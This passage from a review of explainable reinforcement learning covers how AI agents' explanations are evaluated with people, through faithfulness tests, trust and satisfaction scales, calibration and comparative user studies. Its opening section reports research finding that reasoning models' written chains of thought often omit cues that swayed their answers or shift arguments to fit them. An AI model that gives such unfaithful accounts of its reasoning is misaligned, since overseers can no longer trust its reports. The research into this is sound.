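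This check can catch false statements about behaviour but miss false reasons for it. If the sign and the water always appear together, "it avoids the water" and "it avoids the sign" fit the record equally well.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve problems. These models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers can easily take this text for the model's explanation of its answer.

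To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers add a cue to a question, such as a user's suggested answer, and check whether the model mentions the cue when it affects the answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) report that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. R1's written reasoning was much more informative, but it still left out the cue's influence in about four in ten cases.

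How much a model discloses also depends on the cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found problems even without planted cues by looking for contradictions, such as a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions and changing its argument to fit. Reasoning models generally did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

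Training may be part of the cause. Chua and Evans found some evidence that training with reward models makes a language model's responses less faithful.

A chain of thought differs from the other explanations in this section because the model writes it before the answer, and it can help produce that answer. Researchers can test whether it does by cutting the text short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. An explainer like TalkToAgent's works after the agent has acted, so its words can't have influenced the action.

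But a chain of thought isn't designed for a user who wants an explanation. It may contain many steps the user doesn't need and never address the alternative they have in mind. It is also less complete than MYCIN's explanations. MYCIN displayed the rules it applied, but a chain of thought doesn't show the neural network calculations that produce each word.

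## How to measure whether an explanation helps

Researchers usually test an explanation by measuring its fidelity to the agent, people's opinions of it, or what people can do with it. They can check fidelity without users by comparing the explanation with the agent. They measure opinions with self-reported measures, in which participants rate their own understanding, satisfaction, confidence or trust. They measure what people can do with objective measures, such as how often participants correctly predict the agent's behaviour.

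An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the delivery robot reacts to the warning sign and not the water, the explanation "it avoids the wet floor" is false, but it predicts the route correctly whenever the sign and the water appear together. A printout of every number in the robot's neural network would have perfect fidelity but help almost nobody. In *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues conclude that neither users' impressions nor their performance can establish fidelity, so researchers have to test it separately.

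### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most papers on explainable reinforcement learning include no test with people. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers in the 2022 version of their survey and in 16 of the 74 in a later version, a slightly smaller share. They add that some of these studies measure only whether people believe an explanation is useful, which doesn't show that it is.

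In the wider field of explainable AI, too, few evaluations appear to involve people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of about 20%. Of the 97 user studies it reviews, 25 tested participants' understanding and 22 asked participants to rate their own, but only nine did both.

### What satisfaction and trust scales show

Many researchers take their questionnaires from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). Its satisfaction scale has eight statements, which participants rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Participants say whether they understand the explanation and find it satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals. They also say whether it tells them how to use the system, how accurate the system is and when to trust it. Recent studies that use this scale include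 *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025).

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand, so a high score on their satisfaction scale is evidence of that feeling, not of understanding. Their evidence for the scale is also limited. They asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether the scale's statements were relevant, and found good agreement. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of things such as cruise control. The good ones scored higher, but the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p just under 0.08). The bad explanations were sparse and contained errors, so this test doesn't show whether the scale can detect a well-written explanation that teaches users nothing.

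*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested explanations on 189 people, who had to choose the best age for someone to start drawing a US state pension. After each practice question, one group received a "placebic" explanation with no new information, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run." Another group learned the reason, for example that a person with a long life ahead gains from waiting for higher monthly payments. A third group saw only the correct answers. In a later test without explanations, the average error was 2.5 years for the group given reasons and 3.1 years for the placebic group, a significant difference. The two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations.

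Other ratings in the same study were somewhat informative. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), although they gave this rating after seeing their test results. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022) also describes a questionnaire whose scores correlated with performance. Ratings can therefore be useful alongside a test, and they show whether people are likely to want an explanation.

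The trust scale also has eight statements. They cover the system's predictability, reliability, safety and speed, whether it outperforms a novice, and whether the person is confident in it, is wary of it and likes using it. Hoffman and colleagues did not test this scale, but inferred that it was reliable because it overlaps with older ones.

The main difficulty is that a higher score means more trust, whether or not the system deserves it. One statement is that the user can count on the tool to be correct all the time, and a well-informed person should disagree with that for almost any real agent. A good explanation can rightly lower trust, for example by showing that the robot avoids wet floors only when there is a sign. Hoffman and colleagues recognise that both trust and mistrust can be unjustified. They recommend measuring trust repeatedly, after people have had time to use the system,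 instead of once at the end.

### Tests of what people can do

To measure actionability, Gyevnar and Towers suggest different tests for debugging an agent and for working alongside one. Applied to the delivery robot, their measures are:

| Purpose | Measure | What participants do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Next action (task prediction) | Say which route the robot will take | Share of correct predictions |
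| Debugging | Goal identification | Say which reward function the robot was trained on | Share of correct choices |
| Debugging | Sub-goal | Say what the robot is trying to do over the next few steps | Share of answers that match the researchers' label |
| Debugging | Counterfactual | Say what change would send the robot down the short corridor | Whether the change works, and how small it is |
| Teaming | Task completion | Deliver parcels together with the robot | Parcels delivered |
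| Teaming | Conflict between agents | Share the corridors with the robot | Times they block each other or do the same job |
| Both | Time taken | Any of the tasks above | Seconds per answer or per task |

Task prediction is the easiest to set up, because researchers only have to run the policy and compare its actions with people's predictions. But people can often guess the answer, and when an agent takes thousands of steps, they may be able to predict each next step without understanding its overall plan. If the agent has very many possible actions, researchers have to offer a short list, and their choice of wrong answers affects how hard the question is.

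Goal identification tests understanding of the agent's behaviour as a whole. Suppose researchers train three robots, with penalties of 5, 30 and 60 for a fall. When the long route is five steps, the second and third robots both take it, so an observer can't tell them apart. When it is eight steps, only the third robot does. Researchers therefore need a separate agent for each reward function, and situations in which those agents behave differently.

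Sub-goals lie between a single action and the overall goal, and are often what a developer wants to know. But researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so they label situations by hand. If a robot heads for a lift that stands next to a charger, a researcher may label the sub-goal "recharge", and a participant who correctly says "take the lift" would lose a point.

For a counterfactual question, participants might choose between lowering the fall rate in the short corridor from 10% to 8% and lowering it to 4%. Only the second change makes the short corridor the better route, because its value becomes 7 − 40 × 0.04 = 5.4, which is more than the 5 from the long route. Checking one proposed change is simple, but proving that no smaller change would work can take a lot of computation.

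An explanation can also contain the answer to the test question. "It will take the long route because the floor is slippery" states the next action, and a chart of expected rewards can reveal the goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) used four Ms. Pac-Man agents. Only the agent trained to lose a life quickly had negative rewards, so participants who saw the expected rewards could identify it from the minus signs.

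Asking about a new situation reduces this problem. Suppose staff read that the robot would take the short corridor if it fell there less than once in twenty trips. They then see a floor plan where the long route takes six steps and the robot falls in the short corridor on 6% of trips. People who memorised "one in twenty" will predict the long route, but the robot would take the short one, which is worth 7 − 40 × 0.06 = 4.6, against 4 for the long route. Someone who understood that the robot weighs extra steps against falls is more likely to predict this correctly.

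Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret. People may answer quickly because the explanation is clear or because they are guessing, and slowly because they are confused or thinking carefully. Towers and colleagues tested four explanations, and with one of them, participants took longer over correct answers than over wrong ones, so a researcher who assumed that faster answers were better would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

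Task completion is closer to what an employer cares about, but a capable robot delivers most parcels whether or not anyone reads its explanations. Measuring what the explanations add requires a comparison with the same team working without them. People can also do a job well without understanding it. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which participants successfully controlled a simulated industrial process with a limited or incorrect understanding of how it worked. The result also depends on the score chosen, because an explanation that makes people check each decision may prevent errors but slow the work down.

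If researchers only count conflicts, a team can score well by doing little. Gyevnar and Towers describe a game in which a soldier protects a farmer from skeletons. The two could stand side by side all day without getting in each other's way while the farmer does no farming. Researchers should therefore report the work completed as well as the number of conflicts, and decide beforehand what counts as a conflict.

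### Measures computed from the explanation itself

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, is much less confident in user studies. He argues that researchers may design them in ways that confirm what they hope to find, and that participants may approve of explanations with low fidelity. He also cites a study of 3,800 people in which more detailed explanations made performance worse. He proposes four measures that don't depend on participants:

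- **Performance difference (D)** compares the unreadable model with the best readable one. If they are 99.5% and 95.5% accurate, the designer has to decide whether four percentage points justify giving up readability.
- **Number of rules (R)** subtracts a penalty of λ × (rules − c) from the performance score. The designer chooses the penalty per rule, λ, and the number of rules that carry no penalty, c. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02.
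- **Number of features (F)** applies the same formula to the inputs the explanation uses.
- **Stability (S)** subtracts λ × (1 − similarity), where similarity compares the explanations produced after small changes to the data.

The decision tree for the delivery robot's policy has 15 questions and 16 endpoints, each of which is a rule, so its penalty under R is 15 × 0.005 = 0.075. The one-line version of the policy, which compares the extra steps with 40 times the fall risk, has two rules, so its penalty is only 0.005. R therefore favours the version that shows the trade-off more clearly, but it would give the same penalty to two rules with obscure inputs.

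These measures can still suffer from confirmation bias, contrary to Rosenfeld's claim, because researchers choose which measures to report and how to set the penalties. For example, setting c to 16 removes the tree's penalty. Wachowiak and colleagues make a similar objection and point to evidence that people sometimes prefer complex explanations with several causes.

D is also a weak test of fidelity, because policies that earn the same reward can behave differently. If D is zero, that is a good reason to use the readable policy, but it doesn't show that the readable policy describes how the other policy behaves.

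Rosenfeld's measures are still useful as a first check. They need few resources, other researchers can repeat them exactly, and researchers can use them to rule out an explanation that is unstable or far too long before recruiting participants. They can't show that the remaining explanations help people. Rosenfeld still sees a role for participants, since he suggests user studies to set the penalties.

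### What a sound study needs

A control group that receives no explanation shows what people can work out by themselves. If a study only compares explanations with each other, one of them will score best even if they all make people perform worse than they would with no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that the control group could instead receive a plain description of the agent's next action, provided that participants aren't tested on that action. Another group given placebic or random explanations can show whether any benefit comes from the content or just from having something extra to read.

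Researchers also need to know how well people could do by guessing. With four equally likely answers, this baseline is 25%, but often the answers aren't equally likely. On the four floor plans with long routes of 4, 5, 6 and 8 steps, the robot takes the long route three times, so a participant who always answers "long" scores 75%. A score of 70% is worse than that, even though it is above the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

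A test with few questions per person can't separate knowledge from luck. With four questions and four options each, someone who guesses has a 26% chance of getting at least half right. With 12 questions, the chance is about 5%. A study also needs enough people, however many questions each one answers. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), participants chose which of four objectives matched a set of a language model's responses. The study sensibly included randomly selected responses as a control and compared the results with the 25% expected from guessing. But its 400 judgments came from only 20 people, so one person who misunderstood the task could have affected about 20 judgments. The statistical test nevertheless treated every judgment as independent.

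Comprehension checks help researchers tell whether an explanation is bad or participants misunderstood the task. Towers and colleagues asked two questions about the survey and removed anyone who got both wrong, then checked that participants understood what each type of explanation showed. Even a check like this can be lenient, because if both questions had four options, 44% of people who guessed would pass. The same exclusion rules should apply to every group.

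Participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation, and their task should resemble the real one. Online volunteers can stand in for office workers waiting for a parcel, but not for the building's safety officer. Rong and colleagues report one study in which explanations helped novices perform better but made experts perform worse. Experts are hard to recruit, so researchers often show each expert every type of explanation instead of dividing them into groups. The researchers then need to vary the order from one expert to the next, because people learn about the agent as they go.

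Rong and colleagues also recommend registering the hypotheses, measures and rules for excluding data before the study begins. This partly addresses Rosenfeld's worry about confirmation bias, because researchers can't quietly change the test after seeing the results.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking for a confidence rating and a reason with every prediction, because a dispatcher who is wrong but unsure may check before acting, while one who is certain probably won't. Researchers can then measure calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy.

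Suppose three dispatchers each predict the robot's route on 20 mornings. Each is 90% sure of ten predictions and 60% sure of the other ten, so their average confidence is 75%.

| Dispatcher | Correct when 90% sure | Correct when 60% sure | Overall accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 75% | 0 points |
| Ben | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 75% | 30 points |
| Cara | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 15 points |

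The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level of confidence. For Cara, it is

(10/20) × |90 − 60| + (10/20) × |60 − 60| = 15 percentage points

Cara is overconfident, because her average confidence of 75% exceeds her accuracy of 60%. Ben's average confidence matches his accuracy, but he is most often wrong when he feels most certain, so his confidence would mislead him about which answers to check. A study that reported only averages would find no difference between Ben and Ana.

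Good calibration doesn't show that someone understands the robot, because a person who guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence is also well calibrated. Towers and colleagues measured confidence on a five-point scale from "Very Unconfident" to "Very Confident", which can show whether accuracy rises with confidence. But to calculate a calibration error, researchers would have to ask for percentages or decide what percentage each phrase stands for.

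### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

When an agent gives advice, researchers can measure whether people rely on it appropriately. Rong and colleagues describe frequent agreement with wrong advice as overtrust, and infrequent agreement with correct advice as undertrust. A study therefore has to record how often people agree with the advice when it is wrong and when it is correct.

Suppose the robot recommends one of its two routes on each of 100 mornings, and a dispatcher accepts or overrides the recommendation. The advice is right on 80 mornings. On the other 20 it is wrong, because the state of the floor has changed since training. Three groups of dispatchers receive different explanations, with these average results:

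| Explanation | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88 | 72 + 4 = 76 |
| "I have chosen the best route for you" | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 + 0 = 80 |
| The fall rate the robot expects, and when it last used the corridor | 74 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 80 | 74 + 14 = 88 |

The third explanation leads to more overrides and the best decisions, because dispatchers can compare the robot's information with what they know about the floor. The second improves decisions slightly, from 76 to 80, but it does so by making people accept everything, and they would do equally well if the robot chose the route without them. A researcher who measured only how often people followed the advice would choose the second explanation and rank the third below no explanation.

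Such a study needs enough cases of bad advice. If the robot were right on 98 mornings out of 100, a participant who accepted every recommendation would look almost perfect, and the other two mornings would provide little evidence of whether anyone can spot a mistake.

*ReShap* (2026) describes a "trust calibration" task in which participants watch pairs of clips, one of an agent's original policy and one of a readable version. They rate on a five-point scale how much they trust each agent's decisions. The ratings can show whether people trust the two policies equally, but not whether that trust is calibrated, because the task doesn't compare the ratings with how often each policy makes a good decision.

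## What comparative user studies have found

Researchers who develop a new kind of explanation usually test it against an older one or against no explanation. Far fewer studies compare several established kinds in the same test, though designers need such comparisons to choose between them.

### Saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) compared saliency maps with reward bars in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent controls a tank and chooses what to attack at each of 14 decision points. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for damaging its own side. The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none was studying computer science or had taken an AI course.

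One group saw saliency maps, which marked the objects that most affected the agent's estimates. Another saw reward bars, which split each Q-value into six types of reward. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw only the game. At each decision point, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, everyone described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored these mental models against four main ideas, one of which was that the agent tries to maximise its score.

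In Anderson and colleagues' study, participants who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), while participants who saw only one of the two did not. But this doesn't show that both together are better than reward bars alone. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, the difference was significant (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

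The two explanations also helped people notice different things. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging its own side, although it hardly ever attacked a friend once trained. Its estimates came from SARSA, so they still reflected random attacks made during training. Only eight participants spotted this flaw, and all of them had seen the bars. Fifteen noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, and ten of those had seen the maps.

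Participants with reward bars reported more mental effort than those with saliency maps alone. The increase in time pressure for people with both explanations was greater than the sum of the increases for bars alone and maps alone. However, this group also had up to four times as many saliency maps as the maps-only group, so some of the strain may have come from the number of maps rather than from combining two kinds of explanation.

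At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations predicted the agent's choice worst and the group with neither predicted it best. At one of them, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations predicted this, while one with both tried to weigh the agent's own health, which side each object was on and how much health the enemies had, and chose the wrong target.

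Reward bars helped more when the agent's priorities were surprising. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, and both groups with bars did better than the other two at all three decisions that involved tanks. An average over the 14 decisions would have hidden these gains and losses. The group that described the agent best was at times the worst at predicting what it would do, so neither test can replace the other.

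### Working out what an agent is trying to do

Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents to test whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. The first agent earned a point for each dot it ate, and the second earned a point for each energy pill and each ghost it ate. The third earned half a point for every step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every step, so it learned to lose a life as fast as possible.

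The researchers recruited 100 people online, and each of them answered four questions with each of four explanations:

- **Dataset Similarity Explanation** played a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its training.
- **The temporal reward summary** gave the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, as text and a chart.
- **The next-action statement** said in words what the agent would do next.
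- **SARFA** highlighted the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how easy it was to identify the goal and how well the explanation helped them understand it.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity | 53.0% | 44 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Temporal reward summary | 34.9% | 9 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
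| Next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 22.5% | 5 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

SARFA was no better than guessing by either measure. With guessing, 25% of answers would be correct, and about five people in 100 would get at least three right.

Nearly two-thirds of the reward summary's moderate advantage over chance came from one agent. Participants correctly identified this agent, whose goal was to lose a life, 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% for the other three. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs alone.

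Participants who saw the next-action statement also did well on one agent, the one that tried to survive, with 46.5% of their answers correct. But they chose "survive" for 36% of all their answers, when it was correct for 25%, so part of that score reflects a preference for the answer. Towers and colleagues suspect that people find it easier to believe that an agent wants to stay alive or eat dots than that it wants to die.

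With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for every agent. For example, participants most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues point out that a saliency map can reveal a goal only if the features people consider important for that goal are the ones the network relies on. A map of what influences one move may also contain too little information to identify a goal.

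Dataset Similarity was the only explanation that clearly beat chance for all four agents, with accuracy from 40.5% to 69.3%. It was also the only one that showed the agent playing. An ordinary video of the same agent might have worked just as well, but no participant saw one. Towers had helped develop the two explanations that performed best, though the paper does report that the reward summary helped little with three of the agents.

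### Confidence and accuracy

Participants also rated their confidence in every answer. The table gives the percentage correct at each level, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Confidence | Dataset Similarity | Temporal reward summary | Next action | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 60.3% (58) | 35.5% (31) | 20.8% (48) | 24.4% (45) |
| Confident | 55.9% (213) | 36.9% (149) | 29.7% (172) | 23.8% (143) |
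| Neutral | 48.9% (92) | 32.6% (132) | 28.7% (129) | 25.2% (115) |
| Unconfident | 31.2% (32) | 30.6% (72) | 28.6% (42) | 16.9% (83) |
| Very unconfident | 80.0% (5) | 56.2% (16) | 55.6% (9) | 21.4% (14) |

People were confident or very confident in 859 of the 1,600 answers, and only 38% of those were correct. Accuracy rose clearly with confidence only for Dataset Similarity, excluding the five answers in its lowest confidence category. With the next-action statement, the most confident answers were the least accurate.

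Participants' ratings of whole explanations were also a poor guide to how accurately they identified the agent's goal. They rated the next-action statement almost as highly as Dataset Similarity for helping them understand the goal (3.50 against 3.56), even though they identified it about half as often with the next-action statement. They rated the reward summary lowest, but it ranked second for accuracy.

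Towers and colleagues say that four questions per explanation were too few, and that they should have checked participants' attention throughout the survey instead of only testing comprehension near the start. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing. The agents also sometimes made poor moves, which may have obscured their goals. Inattention can't be the whole reason for the low scores, because the same people did much better with Dataset Similarity.

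### Explanations that people rate highly

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared more kinds of explanation, but not for reinforcement learning. Their 286 participants answered common-sense questions about imaginary people with help from a virtual assistant. The researchers wrote the assistant's suggestions and explanations and did not use a trained policy. The study can therefore show how people react to different forms of explanation, but not whether any of them would convey how an agent behaves over time.

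The study compared no explanation with seven kinds of explanation, including decision trees, counterfactuals and similar past cases. Participants rated how well they understood and could use what the assistant told them, on a scale from 30 to 210. The average rating was 177 for counterfactuals, 158 for no explanation and 145 for a table of probabilities. But the kind of explanation did not significantly affect participants' accuracy, their trust or how often they followed the assistant's advice. The assistant was wrong on five of the 14 main questions, and no kind of explanation made people significantly better at rejecting its mistakes.

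The questionnaire's scores had a correlation of 0.56 with trust but only 0.15 with performance, so a high score was a much better sign that someone trusted the assistant than that they answered well. The correlation with performance, though weak, is one of the few points in favour of self-reported measures.

In a master's thesis at Washington State University, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to make videos of reinforcement learning agents playing Ms. Pac-Man and to collect data about how they played. The 232 participants received a video, an explanation built from the data, or a combination of the two. They predicted moves, identified risks and important parts of the maze, and judged how capable the agents were.

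The explanations built from data led to more correct answers, but the most helpful explanation depended on the context. Participants' reported trust in an assessment did not directly correlate with their performance. Pierson concludes that researchers should measure trust and effectiveness separately.

### Explanations while working with an agent

Someone who works alongside an agent has to read or hear its explanations while doing something else. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) studied this in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, using Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players prepare and serve soup in a cramped kitchen. Their agent used a learned high-level policy to select a subtask and a second policy to carry it out. The program turned the selected subtask into an explanation such as "I'm going to pick up an onion."

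Thirty-eight people played four rounds with text explanations, spoken explanations or none. The groups with explanations averaged 114 points and the group without averaged 125, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Scores improved faster with explanations (9.3 points a round against 4.6), but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.087) and may only mean that those groups started with lower scores. With so few participants, the study could detect only large effects.

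The one clear effect of speech was a weaker bond with the agent. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who heard the explanations rated this bond at 3.23, compared with 4.26 for text and 4.65 for no explanation. Fernandes and Sardinha think this happened because the agent selects its subtask again at every time step, so it could announce one task and switch to another a moment later. One participant in the text group complained that it "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C." Others in that group hardly noticed the messages, whereas participants who heard them could not ignore them.

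These sentences had high fidelity, since each one reported the subtask the policy had selected at that moment, but they misled people, who took them as commitments. If the delivery robot announced its route at the depot but could change it at the next corner, a colleague with a trolley would be better off without the announcement.

Almost all the participants were experienced gamers, so explanations may have had little to add. In an earlier Minecraft study by Paleja and colleagues, which used an agent that followed hand-written rules, brief reports of what the agent was doing helped novices, while explanations made experts perform worse.

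### Doctors and air traffic controllers

Few comparisons involve people whose job is to judge the decisions in question. One exception, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), tested the AI Clinician. This system was trained by reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Eighty-six intensive care doctors each prescribed doses for 16 patients. In each case, they saw either the patient's details alone or the details with one of three additions: what other doctors had prescribed, the system's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation of which measurements had influenced it most.

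When doctors saw the recommendation alone, the fluid doses they prescribed differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those prescribed without extra information. When they also saw the explanation, the average difference was 85, so the explanation did not increase the recommendation's influence. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained recommendations. Some said that the highlighted measurements made no physiological sense.

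The study measured influence rather than decision quality because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients. An explanation that led a doctor to reject a bad recommendation would therefore count as having less influence. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, assessed decision quality by asking 228 US critical care physicians to make six difficult treatment decisions with imperfect AI advice. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Those who received a less prescriptive type of advice did so 42.9% of the time.

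That experiment compared types of advice, not explanations of a policy, but the less prescriptive advice led to worse decisions. This poses a problem for Miller's proposal that systems should help people weigh the options instead of defending recommendations. Sivaraman and colleagues think weak recommendations probably prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

Professionals can also use explanations to find fault with an agent. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers think aloud as they watched two agents direct simulated traffic. One agent followed rules and the other calculated the most efficient plans, so neither used reinforcement learning. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision.

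In one case, the rule-based agent marked an aircraft because a faster one was behind it. The controllers objected that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, which was "basically nothing". The display showed them where the agent was too cautious, which gave them a reason to trust it less. These findings are preliminary and lack a comparison group, but the controllers were using professional knowledge that few online volunteers would have.

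### Which disagreements are real

The studies differ in so many ways that their results are hard to rank on a single scale.

| Study | Participants | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 people without AI training | Described an agent and predicted its actions | Both explanations improved descriptions but sometimes worsened predictions |
| Towers and colleagues | 100 online volunteers | Identified an agent's goal | Only the training video clearly beat chance for every goal |
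| Silva and colleagues | 286 online workers | Answered questions with an assistant's help | Ratings differed, but accuracy and trust did not |
| Pierson | 232 people | Predicted moves and assessed agents | Data led to more correct answers than videos |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | 38 people, mostly gamers | Played alongside an agent | No significant effect on scores |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 intensive care doctors | Prescribed drug and fluid doses | The explanation added no influence |

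Reward explanations seem to work in some studies and fail in others, but the studies tested different kinds of explanation. Anderson and colleagues used bars with names such as "enemy fort damaged", and Septon and colleagues also tested named bars, on driving and Pac-Man agents. The temporal summary showed the amounts and times of rewards without naming their source. To tell the dot-eating agent from the surviving one, participants who saw the summary had to remember each reward function and match it to a pattern of numbers. The summary's poor result is therefore not evidence against named bars.

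Studies of saliency maps differ in their results, but none of these found a significant benefit from the maps alone. The benefit nearly reached significance in Anderson and colleagues' pooled comparison. Adding maps to video clips made no significant difference in Huber and colleagues' study, and people shown maps in the goal test did no better than guessing. The most favourable result came from people who watched one agent make 14 decisions, saw the outcome each time and had separate maps for different types of information.

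It is less clear whether combining explanations helps. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a highway-driving agent in which reward decomposition and simulated alternatives worked better together than separately. Anderson and colleagues' mental model scores are consistent with this, but Septon and colleagues found no significant overall gain from adding important moments to reward bars. The results may differ because the studies asked participants different kinds of questions. Reward bars alone can show which of two rewards an agent values more, while describing how the agent works draws on several kinds of information. Extra material is also more likely to hinder participants when the answer is obvious without it.

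The two studies of Ms. Pac-Man videos are harder to reconcile. A video was the best explanation in one study but did worse than an explanation built from data in the other. The videos showed different moments, as did the explanations they were compared with. Only a study that gave the same participants both kinds of video and both kinds of data could show whether the results conflict.

Silva and colleagues found a weak link between ratings and accuracy, while Towers and colleagues found none for their overall ratings. The two results are compatible, because a correlation of 0.15 is significant with 286 people, but with 100 people it would have to reach about 0.2 to be significant. Both results suggest that a designer who picks the best-rated explanation will often pick one that helps no more than the others. The doctors' ratings suggest that professional experience doesn't remove this problem.

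### From online volunteers to engineers and operators

Goal identification is meant to imitate debugging, but the volunteers in Towers and colleagues' study had little in common with someone debugging an agent. Half finished the survey, which included 16 goal questions, in about 14 minutes or less. They could not replay a game, change an input or ask for another explanation. Engineers can do all three and already know what a reward function is, so they could find the reward summary much more useful, even though the volunteers found it hardest to understand.

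There is less reason to expect engineers to do better with saliency maps, because Atrey and colleagues found that published researchers had also drawn untested conclusions from them. Engineers' main advantage is that they can test their conclusions with experiments.

Which explanation works best may depend on whether people can keep asking questions. In one study of ASQ-IT, the tool for searching recordings of an agent, people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips made more correct first guesses about the agent's behaviour. ASQ-IT users did better only after they had used the tool to test and revise their guesses, so a survey that collected a single answer per explanation would have favoured the clips.

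Volunteers differ from operators mainly in how well they know the task. A volunteer can learn the rules of Ms. Pac-Man in a minute but can't judge whether 12 knots matters or whether a highlighted blood test is relevant. Professionals' knowledge lets them catch a bad decision, but it can also lead them to dismiss an accurate explanation because the agent relies on a pattern they don't recognise. Studies with volunteers can rule out explanations that nobody understands, but they are a poor guide to how a controller or doctor will use the rest.

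Rachum and colleagues propose to test explanations for engineers by what they help to repair. Their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, gives a language model that writes code a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method. It then scores the repaired agent:

score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

Here P is the agent's performance, and the benchmark limits the score to between 0 and 1. Suppose someone sets the delivery robot's discount factor to 0.8 by mistake, so it takes the short route and earns 3 points a trip instead of 5. A partial repair that sends it the long way on half its trips would raise its average to 4 points a trip and score (4 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.5.

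A language model given each method's explanations has to do better than the same model given none. The researchers predict that, for some fault, at least one method will make the model do worse by pointing to a true symptom that isn't the cause. They have not yet run the benchmark. They also plan to compare the model's results with the judgements of about 12 people with software engineering experience, because a language model reads structured text differently from the way a person looks at a picture.
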